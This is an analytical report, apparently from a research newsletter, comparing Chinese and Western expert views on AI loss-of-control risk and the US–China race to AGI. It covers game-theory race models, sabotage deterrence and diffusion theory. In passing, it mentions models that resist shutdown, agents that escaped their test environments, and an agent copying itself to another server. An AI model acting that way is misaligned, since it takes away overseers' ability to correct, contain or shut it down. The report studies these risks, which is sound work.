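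In 2023, the year before Andrew Yao warned that humanity could be eliminated, he and Zhang Ya-Qin launched a series of scientists' dialogues with Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The first statement, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* by CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, describes a "serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". Its signatories also thought that AI might pose an existential risk. A joint statement is weaker evidence of one person's view than an essay, because a group drafts it and people sign texts they only mostly agree with.

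Zhang doubts that language models truly understand the physical world. Several Chinese scientists seem to believe both that today's AI is limited and that tomorrow's could be deadly, and the two beliefs are consistent. Wu Hequan, a member of the Academy of Engineering, calls large models essentially statistical and denies that they have genuine perception, in an interview that the newspaper headlined *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (China Daily, 2026). The scientists' meeting in April 2026 focused on misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a news item from the institute Zhang founded, reports a warning that groups with little technical skill could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year.

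Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had not spoken publicly about the danger of losing control of AI before July 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, he argued that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself. Once it ran its own training, he said, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing AI into use might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) treats the speech as notable because Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. That is reasonable, but the warning took up one slide, and it is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same message.

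Fang Binxing, best known for helping to build China's internet filtering system, approaches AI as a security engineer. He is the last-named author of *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of language-model risks in the same Academy journal. The study traces risks to a model's internal complexity and its interactions with the outside world. AI and human experts then analyse real incidents together and grade the risks as high, medium or low. The abstract mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Because the method relies on real incidents, it suits data leaks and misuse but is of little use for assessing a disaster that has never happened.

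Huang Tiejun's views have changed more. In 2015 he hoped that humanity might merge into the evolution of a "superbrain", while admitting that it could be a devil. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. By 2025 he preferred to build stronger defences faster.

Some foreign readers suspect that such statements are for show. Logogram thinks this unlikely, since many come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not publicized in English. Scientists in China, as elsewhere, may still want to look farsighted.

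### CAICT's ranking

In a separate report from November 2025, CAICT ranked loss of control fairly low. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranks risks by the severity and likelihood of the harm and the maturity of the technology.

| Priority | Risks | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Those already appearing in current systems (CAICT gives no examples) | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
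| Medium to low | AGI-related self-awareness and loss of control | Extremely severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or risks of limited reach | Little threat so far |

There is a good case for this ranking. A ministry has a limited number of inspectors, and rules for a technology that nobody has built would probably be bad. A medium-to-low priority also doesn't mean neglect, since CAICT recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

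The usual objection is that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone in China amounts to about 1.4 million expected deaths, far more than any data leak could cause. CAICT could reply that nobody can defend the one-in-a-thousand estimate. A better objection is that if preparation takes years, low likelihood in the near term is a poor reason to start late. CAICT's own evidence was also already changing. The January report describes models that resist shutdown, warns that static defences no longer work, and notes that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice, with huge potential risks. Yet it says little more about the subject, apart from a closing passage on the distant future. It also describes, with apparent approval, a worldwide shift of attention from broad risks to those that hold back industry.

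CAICT's testing has shifted in a similar way. As ChinAI noted, CAICT's April 2024 safety benchmark included questions about power-seeking and hostility to humanity, while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination. The January report lists "frontier" as one of five dimensions in a new version, so the narrowing may be temporary.

The institute's staff may not all think alike. Two of them, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, the report that Zeng co-led in the same month as the ranking. It describes risks to "even human survival", though some contributors only provided comments. Outside CAICT, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes the threat of superintelligence seriously enough to want the State Council to be able to halt development. Weng Chunlu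 (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, criticises existing research for treating AI like any other social risk, and proposes that governments plan for an "AI Chernobyl". Weng was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, so the paper should not be read as the Party's view, but it shows that worst-case thinking is acceptable there.

### Marxist objections to machine agency

Some Chinese philosophers doubt the argument at a more basic level. Marx wrote in *Capital* that the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect pictures the building before raising it. Many Marxists hold that only people who work and live in a society can have aims in this sense. If they are right, a machine can carry out an aim without having one of its own, so it makes no sense to say that its goals differ from ours.

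Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, comes close to this view in a 2026 article, which Cowhig (2026) translated into English in *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*. Wang holds that human thought is a product of social and historical practice, and that AI lacks both this grounding and "the self-awareness of the subject". He expects AI to greatly surpass human thought and to replace more and more of it, but he concludes that people who can create AI "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

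In a related argument, *审思与扬弃* (2026), an article in a Chinese university journal, treats AI's apparent intelligence as human power that people have put into an object. It argues that this appearance of intelligence has created many illusions.

Wang's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. People create many things they can't control, including financial crises. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels compared modern bourgeois society to a sorcerer who has lost control of the powers he summoned. Marx's theory of alienation, in which workers' own products come to dominate them, is close to a theory of losing control. A Marxist could therefore accept the danger of losing control of AI without believing that machines have an inner life.

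Denying that AI has aims also doesn't answer Russell's argument. The third premise requires only a system that reliably picks actions that lead to some result. A chess program doesn't want to win in any human sense, but it still picks moves that help it win. The Marxist objection is much stronger against versions of the argument like that of Liu and colleagues, in which the danger depends on consciousness.

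Chinese philosophers also disagree among themselves. Yang Qingfeng (2025) of Fudan University, in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, rejects the idea that AI will develop smoothly from today's tools into superintelligence. Yang sees a break at the point where AI changes from a tool into an agent, and describes superintelligence as a new kind of "other" that people will have to face. Philosophers at Fudan have also imagined a society in which people and machines live together under "intelligent contracts", which would treat machines as more than tools.

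### Do the two communities agree on the risks?

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA in September 2026 that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks". He said the difference was in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Many people who work between the two countries say something similar.

Tse is right about the list of dangers. Cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and loss of control appear in the technical work of both countries. Hendrycks and a CAICT researcher both appear in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Singer and colleagues date concern among Chinese scientists to the late 2010s, so the agreement isn't new. They also find that safety has ranked below economic growth in China, which fits the second half of Tse's claim.

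But people who sign joint statements are a poor sample of either community, because they already agreed enough to come to the meetings. Wang Weiguang doesn't attend, and Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute much of what the meetings produce. The split within each country over whether loss of control is a real prospect is wider than any gap between Russell and Yao. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a commentary from Tsinghua, Dong Ting (2025) also warns that the consensus at such conferences is only apparent, and interprets American talk of existential risk as partly strategic.

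Chinese and American scholars don't always mean the same thing by "loss of control". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature and proposed that control is lost when a system fails to operate according to human-intended objectives, or when people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, a chatbot that invents a court case would count. The computer scientist Zhang Bo used the idea just as broadly in 2022, when he said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary, referring to unreliable neural networks rather than a takeover. An American who hears a Chinese colleague worry about *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") may therefore assume they agree more than they do.

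Tse's formula also leaves out a disagreement over what causes loss of control. Russell expects trouble from a capable system with a badly chosen goal, whether or not it is aware of anything. Liu and colleagues and CAICT link loss of control to a machine becoming self-aware. The difference affects what a government would look for, since an inspector who waits for signs of self-awareness could easily miss an agent that copies itself to another server to help it finish its job.

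## The race to AGI and the balance of power

A government can believe that AGI might escape human control and still hurry to build it, because it fears a rival's AGI more. American strategists have written about this fear at length and have begun to model it mathematically. Chinese specialists in international relations write more about American power and military AI, and few of them discuss AGI by name.

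In a race, each side speeds up because it expects the other to, and usually gives up some caution to do so. Two countries that build AI quickly for their own separate reasons aren't racing in this sense. Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to dominate the world. Strategic stability means that rivals have little reason to attack each other or to arm further. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) divides it, as nuclear strategists usually do, into crisis stability (neither side gains by striking first) and arms-race stability (neither side gains by building more weapons).

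Countries can race to build AGI because they believe it would give them a decisive advantage, even if that belief is wrong. Such a race can also end without war, as the United States and the Soviet Union sustained an arms race for decades without a nuclear exchange.

### The case for racing

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The argument for such a programme has several steps, each open to dispute.

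The race to AGI starts from the idea that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a state would still have to convert AGI into wealth, weapons and influence. AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it wouldn't. This is a good reason to doubt that dominance would be automatic, but it doesn't rule out a large advantage.

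The winner's advantage would also have to last. Supporters of racing expect AI to help build better AI, so that a lead of months would keep growing. But Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt point out in TIME (*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*) that America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only about four years. Software is easier to steal than a bomb, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that the leading companies are far from able to keep out skilled state hackers, so other countries won't be far behind. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which assumes that the US could still catch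 up.

The case for an American race to AGI also assumes that China is racing. CNAS finds a "messy" mix of aims there, in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. An American crash programme based on this assumption could make it true by pushing China to race.

Supporters of racing must also think that a Chinese victory would be worse than the dangers of haste. That judgment depends on their values and on how much they think haste raises the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks it adds one percentage point could reasonably accept that risk to avoid living under Chinese dominance. Accepting an additional 30 points is much harder to defend, because an AGI that nobody controls would threaten both countries, whoever built it.

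Finally, racing makes sense only if haste produces victory, and a rival may respond by speeding up as well. Political scientists call the general problem the security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others feel less safe. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) applies the idea to the United States and China. A company released ChatGPT without any government having decided to race, but it made Chinese officials fear that they were losing the technological competition and that the product threatened the regime's ideological security. They regulated generative AI while also pushing its development, and the success of China's DeepSeek then changed the competition again.

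### A game with two countries

In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the argument as a simple game. Two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which means neglecting safety. Exactly one will build it. The winner receives a benefit A, and the other country receives a smaller benefit B from using the technology later. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm c, which represents misuse, loss of control or war. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than a half.

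Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25.

| Your choice | Rival's choice | Your expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate | Hold back | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 70 | 50 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |
| Hold back | Accelerate | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 30 | 10 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (70 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 30). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. When c is 30, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by holding back too but only 50 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is stable.

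What decides between the two cases is the extra prize a country can expect from accelerating alone:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Here g is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c, and restraint can be stable if g is less than c.

Mutual acceleration, however, is stable at any value of c. In this game, a country that is certain its rival is racing will suffer c whatever it does, so it should race too to improve its chance of winning. This holds even if c stands for human extinction.

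Few governments are that certain. Under these payoffs, a country does better to hold back when q, the probability that its rival will hold back, is greater than g/c. If c is 30, the country must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back, but if c is 200, just over 10 percent is enough. Persuading both governments that the danger is large therefore partly substitutes for building trust.

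Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again and again. In each round there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive, and both countries collect a smaller return from ordinary progress in AI. Call this return C if both hold back and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country must stick to one policy, restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p)(g − c) < C − F.

Restraint is easier to keep up when AGI seems far off, because the ordinary returns then count for more.

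Countries can also threaten to punish cheating. Suppose both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If the ordinary returns are the same either way, RAND's condition for stable restraint reduces to c > (1 − p)g, where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. A country that cheats keeps its head start, worth g, only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it faces the cost c no matter when AGI arrives. With c = 10 and g = 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if played once, but when it is repeated, restraint holds as long as AGI is less than 50 percent likely to arrive in any one round.

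A round here is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 40 percent chance of arriving each year, restraint holds when detection takes one year but collapses when it takes three, because the chance that AGI arrives first is then about 78 percent. This is a strong argument for funding ways to verify what a rival is doing, even before there is any agreement to verify.

Abraham and colleagues call the model "mathematically neutral", but several of its assumptions favour one side of the debate or the other. B must be positive, so losing the race is never a disaster in itself. Anyone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage would probably make B negative. If B is −100, g rises to 50, and the game with c at 30 becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The model also assumes that the cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which favours the other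 side. If a second country's acceleration added 25 to the cost, then with c at 30 each country would do best to hold back whatever its rival did.

In the repeated game, accelerating also changes who builds AGI and how safely, but not when. The model therefore leaves out one of the main objections to racing, that it brings AGI sooner. It also assumes that governments direct their companies, that both sides judge the risks alike and that no third country matters. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The formulas are useful mainly for showing which estimates people would have to agree on, and nobody has measured A, B or c.

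*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a second RAND model, with a more pessimistic result. Both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play makes the outcome worse, whereas in the earlier model it can help. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. The two models differ on the effect of repeated play, which is a good reason not to base policy on either alone.

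### Five problems and a quarrel about speed

RAND's wider work on AGI begins with a February 2025 paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. They name five hard problems for national security: AGI might suddenly produce decisive "wonder weapons", shift the global balance of power, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, threaten security by acting on its own, or make relations between states less stable. A policy that helps with one problem can aggravate another. For instance, racing to get the wonder weapons first could easily worsen instability.

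James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks that wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even AGI won't let one nuclear power safely invade another. If AGI could hack into nuclear command systems, the defender could disconnect them from outside networks. If it gave the attacker perfect missile defence, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. A general could also choose a plan by tossing a coin, and no machine could predict the result without information it won't have. The attacker also can't rehearse a strike that has to destroy every enemy weapon at the first attempt.

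This is the best argument against the claim that the first AGI would settle everything, but it has limits. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they wouldn't stop a rival from pulling far ahead economically or manipulating a country's politics. Fearon himself ranks mass subversion, along with terrorists' access to weapons of mass destruction, among the most worrying effects of AGI. Countries that hid bombs in each other's cities might also deter invasion but face a very high risk of accidents.

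Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may assume the worst. She thinks a faster and more open race would shorten this period, and that AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would read their actions. Brundage thinks speed makes the race more dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening, and a pre-emptive war by a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent.

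Kreps and Brundage partly assume different futures. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so her uncertain period is long. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, going faster would shorten the uncertain period very little. Kreps's argument also depends more on openness than on speed, and she admits that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stays secretive. Racing gives states more reasons for secrecy, so Brundage has the stronger argument here.

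Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that fears a disarming strike with AGI could attack to prevent it even if such a strike is impossible, as Fearon thinks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control suits a technology whose civilian and military versions look the same, and suggest a cartel of leading states and companies instead.

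### Sabotage or endurance

One well-known American alternative to an all-out race relies on deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival approach superintelligence unopposed. It would start with espionage and covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, if those failed, might bomb its data centres. Because each side knows this, they argue, neither should make a bid for dominance. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the situation. To make it more stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities.

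The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the dangerous moment. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people may recognise that moment only in hindsight. A government that waits too long loses, so it will be tempted to act early on poor evidence. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that a huge first-mover advantage would also push countries to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before their rivals could deploy theirs.

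Fearon's argument creates another difficulty, because the nuclear weapons that protect a lagging country from invasion also protect a leading country's data centres from open attack. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat, but it may only delay a project, and a victim that can't identify the saboteur can't deter another attempt. Still, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that a country openly seeking dominance should expect interference, and any plan for an American crash programme has to allow for it.

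Mueller distinguishes three ways to prevent such attacks: make them likely to fail, threaten to punish them, or make peace attractive enough that nobody wants to try. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies mostly on the first. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries produce. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep later options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

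Rideout is attractive because it doesn't need a correct forecast. Resilience is useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047, and a country confident that it can survive coming second has less reason to panic. The strategy would fail if the first AGI brought a decisive advantage, since no amount of preparation would then be enough. It also offers little protection against an AGI that escapes its developers. But the evidence for a lasting decisive advantage is weak, so Rideout seems a better basis for policy than racing or threatening sabotage.

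Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, complain that planning for AI technology has crowded out planning for the country as a whole. They compare six model strategies and look for "no-regret" steps that are worth taking in any case. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, try to reconcile two camps. People who worry about AI itself want a society in which humans keep real influence alongside it, while people who worry about rival states want a stable security order. Predd and colleagues argue that the two goals depend on each other, because nobody can build such a society during a great-power crisis. The argument is persuasive, but both camps can accept it and still disagree about whether to slow down. A Fudan University centre introduced the paper to its readers within the month.

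### Chinese scholars on American power

The best-known Chinese article on the subject in English translation is *A Reshaped World?* by Huang Rihan, a professor of journalism, and Yao Haolong, a master's student in international relations. Written after ChatGPT's release, it argues that the United States has tied leadership in AI to preserving its hegemony. Huang and Yao believe that the first mover gains a strong advantage, resulting in "winner takes all". They argue that a breakthrough in algorithms or computing power spills over into other technologies, and that latecomers end up following the leader's research path and rules.

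Huang and Yao worry particularly about weaker countries. AI reduces the value of cheap labour, which is one of the few things poor countries can sell. A powerful AI could also infer a weaker state's plans from data on shipping and resource movements, while that state could learn little in return. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, 2024), Rebecca Arcesati notes that Xi Jinping had described AI as a chance to "overtake on the curve", meaning to pass the leaders at a turning point. Huang and Yao think overtaking will be hard for countries under chip restrictions.

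They propose that China share data, technology and training with developing countries to break up what they call America's "Technological Democratic Alliance". This is hard to square with their view that the winner takes all, since sharing the runner-up's models then wouldn't change the result. The proposal makes more sense as a way to win friends and influence over technical standards, which they say they want.

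Huang and Yao count unemployment, fraud, privacy and public opinion as matters of national security, alongside weapons. This follows China's official doctrine, the "Holistic Approach to National Security", which treats the survival of the political system, the economy and military defence as parts of one problem. In *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu Qichao applies the doctrine to AI in general, not specifically to AGI. He argues that AI changes how governments make decisions and how power is distributed between states, as well as being a tool for security agencies and a threat. He concludes that a "holistic" analysis has to cover all of these together, rather than treat AI as merely a tool or mainly a threat.

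The broad definition covers dangers that a narrow military one would miss, and Fearon's concern about subversion shows that some Americans also think this way. But it makes almost anything a security matter, including criticism of the government, and gives officials little help in setting priorities. Zhu Qichao also accuses certain major powers of using AI to preserve hegemony, but he is more hopeful than Huang and Yao because he thinks countries that master AI can overtake those ahead of them.

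Work on strategic stability is closer to the American debate. Ding and Jiang argue that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones. They say this could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike in a crisis and, over the longer term, start an arms race in weapons that are harder to inspect and control. They recommend that China greatly improve its own AI-enabled forces while promoting global rules and looking for common interests with Washington. An American reader could fairly object that the first recommendation would cause the instability Ding and Jiang blame on the United States. In *What is nuclear order?* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao argues that the order Washington and Moscow ran during the Cold War has ended and nothing has yet replaced it.

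Three articles in a 2025 issue of a Peking University journal question how the debate is framed. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons make two mistakes. The first is emphasizing that both technologies are disruptive while overlooking how differently they work. The second is treating China and the United States as the rivals in a new Cold War while ignoring everyone else. Both criticisms apply to much American work, including the work on sabotage as deterrence and the two-country games. They apply less to Vaynman and Volpe, who also stress how AI differs from nuclear technology.

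Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), argues that asking whether countries compete or cooperate over AI is too simple. Qi sorts their dealings by how great the risk is and how easily people can identify it, which produces four types: regulation and prevention, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious isolation. Two countries can therefore race to build language models while they cooperate on green industry. Qi adds that states that judge a risk differently will also differ in how much they want to cooperate. This problem does not arise in RAND's model, where both countries have the same view of c.

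Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The Impact of Generative AI on International Security"), describe a slower route to conflict. Generative AI makes it cheap to produce material for cognitive warfare, the attempt to shape what another country's people and leaders believe. This material changes quickly and pollutes the information that everyone relies on. Jia and Wang expect deeper hostility between states and a higher risk of war, even without a race to AGI.

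### A military essay on AGI

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the clearest Chinese military text on AGI, appeared in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, on 21 January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who wrote it, work at China's National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. They give the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI", which they describe as intelligence on a par with a human's, so they evidently don't mean general-purpose AI.

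Rong and Hu consider whether AGI might prevent wars by reducing miscalculation, a hope Kreps expressed eight months later. They think it could correct some errors, but expect its opacity to cause new ones and its precise predictions to make leaders overconfident. They also argue that AGI would favour the attacker, so the best defence might be to strike first. Unlike nuclear weapons, it would spread easily, and countries that feel behind might use systems in battle before they are ready.

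They doubt that AGI would make a reliable deterrent, because an AGI weapon is less frightening if people keep the authority to fire it, and giving the machine that authority would mean handing over decisions about life and death. They ask whether humans could control something more intelligent than themselves and conclude that AI must stay under human control. Yet they also tell readers to embrace AGI boldly and to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with it.

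The essay shows that well-placed Chinese officers had thought about AGI as a source of instability, so any American plan that counts on Chinese inattention looks unwise. But one newspaper essay isn't doctrine, even in a paper whose editors check contents against the Party's line. The essay's English translator found no visible follow-up, and says that Chinese military writing moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek.

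### First movers, intentions and the state

Views on first-mover advantage differ within both countries. Huang and Yao, like American supporters of racing, think the winner would take nearly everything. Zhu Qichao and the American think tank CNAS allow that a latecomer could still compete.

The two communities disagree much more about intentions. Huang and Yao, Zhu Qichao, and Ding and Jiang all treat American AI policy as an effort to preserve hegemony, and present China's build-up as defensive or as a benefit to other countries. Many American authors instead worry about what Beijing would do with AGI, and say less about how American dominance would look to China. RAND's model avoids the problem by giving both countries identical motives. This is unrealistic, but it usefully shows that two governments with no aggressive aims could still end up racing.

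Huang and Yao want a central committee to coordinate AI development and warn that technology companies could "hijack" national power. Brundage expects companies to keep leading, with growing help from government. In RAND's model, countries decide whether to accelerate, an assumption that fits neither China nor the United States perfectly and fits the United States less well. If Washington can't restrain its own companies, Beijing has little reason to trust its promise to hold back. This lowers q in the model, and both countries may accelerate even though each government would have preferred not to.

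## Invention versus widespread use

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, argues that countries have mostly gotten ahead by spreading important technologies through their whole economies, a process economists call diffusion, and that who invented those technologies mattered much less. The case for racing to AGI assumes instead that the country that reaches it first gains the most.

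### Ding's diffusion theory

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding responds to the older idea that countries gain power by dominating new industries. On that view, a country makes a breakthrough, its companies capture the new industry, and the profits make the country strong until rivals catch up.

Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving for decades and have uses almost everywhere. It goes roughly like this:

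1. A general-purpose technology does little for growth at first, because companies have to redesign their work around it.
2. The gains arrive decades later and come from many industries.
3. A country that adopts the technology more widely than its rivals therefore grows faster for a long time, even if it invented little.
4. How widely a country adopts it depends largely on how many ordinary engineers can fit it to particular uses.
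5. Faster growth eventually pays for military and political power.

One of Ding's cases is the United States before the First World War. Britain was the leading economic power in 1870, but the United States pulled ahead, even though Germany's science gave it the best claim to succeed Britain. German chemists led the world, and German companies made most of its synthetic dyes. Ding credits the American rise to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough for factories to make interchangeable parts. British engineers had built many of the early ones, but American manufacturers used them far more widely, to make guns and later sewing machines and bicycles. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who carried the methods from one industry to the next. Electricity, the more famous invention of the period, transformed American factories mostly after 1914, too late to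 explain the country's rise.

The case fits the theory well, though the United States also had a huge home market and millions of immigrants, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The bigger doubt about applying the theory to AGI concerns the fourth step. Adoption is slow partly because skilled people are scarce. An AI that could do an engineer's job could also do much of the work of adapting itself to a factory or an office, so the first country to have it might also be the first to use it widely.

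The theory doesn't automatically favour China, although many Americans assume that China is better at adopting AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on China's new five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites CAICT figures that put cloud utilisation at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. Many Chinese state firms and agencies still run their own small data centres. Ben Murphy of CSET adds that a much larger share of China's scientific breakthroughs comes from state universities and institutes, and that companies struggle to turn them into products. Beijing may talk about adoption so much because it thinks adoption is going badly.

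### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about speed in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adapt to it over decades and stay in charge of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

Their central distinction is between four stages that forecasts of AGI tend to treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as a better way to train models. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption happens when people decide to use a product, and diffusion happens when whole industries reorganise around it. A model might pass the bar exam within months of the invention of a new training method. But a law firm still needs software that can handle its files, its lawyers have to learn when to trust it, and the courts have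 to decide what they will accept. Each stage takes longer in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people.

If this is right, governments will have time to notice problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose non-proliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They think it would be hard to enforce and would leave society dependent on a handful of companies, any of which could fail. They prefer to build resilience by strengthening defences where the harm would occur. For example, it is very hard to build a model that can't write a convincing email for a fraudster, but an email provider can still filter out fraudulent messages. They also want governments to collect better evidence about AI's effects and to help useful applications spread.

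Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading unusually fast, because people could start using a chatbot at work without waiting for their institution to reorganise. They also argued that an AI that speeds up AI research could become dangerous without spreading through hospitals or courts. Later that year, members of both camps published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if it arrived soon, so much of the dispute is now about when it will arrive.

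The progress of 2026 has weakened one part of the argument but left another mostly intact. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute the argument, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for regulators or customers. Naam's finding that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks supports the distinction between what a model can do and what people get out of it.

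METR's results from Anthropic are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. An AI company invents the methods, builds the tools and is their first user, so the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor separate happen almost at once. If AI has doubled the pace of improvement there, slow adoption in hospitals did not prevent it. The agents that escaped their test environments in the summer also count against the idea that people can easily limit how much power an AI has.

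Progress may still be slower outside software. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes work by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, who see a fairly clear path for self-improving AI in software engineering but greater obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery. A country could therefore have extremely capable AI in a few laboratories and a mostly unchanged economy. Whether that country would gain much power depends on what the AI can do without widespread use, and cyberattacks require very little of that.

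### Lu's two national paths

*A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026) applies the contrast between invention and use to whole countries. Lu Chuanying, who works on cyberspace governance at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, starts from the premise that nobody knows which method will produce AGI, when it will arrive or what it will do to society. Lu argues that private investors facing this uncertainty may all crowd into one method, so the state has to make long exploration affordable and politically acceptable.

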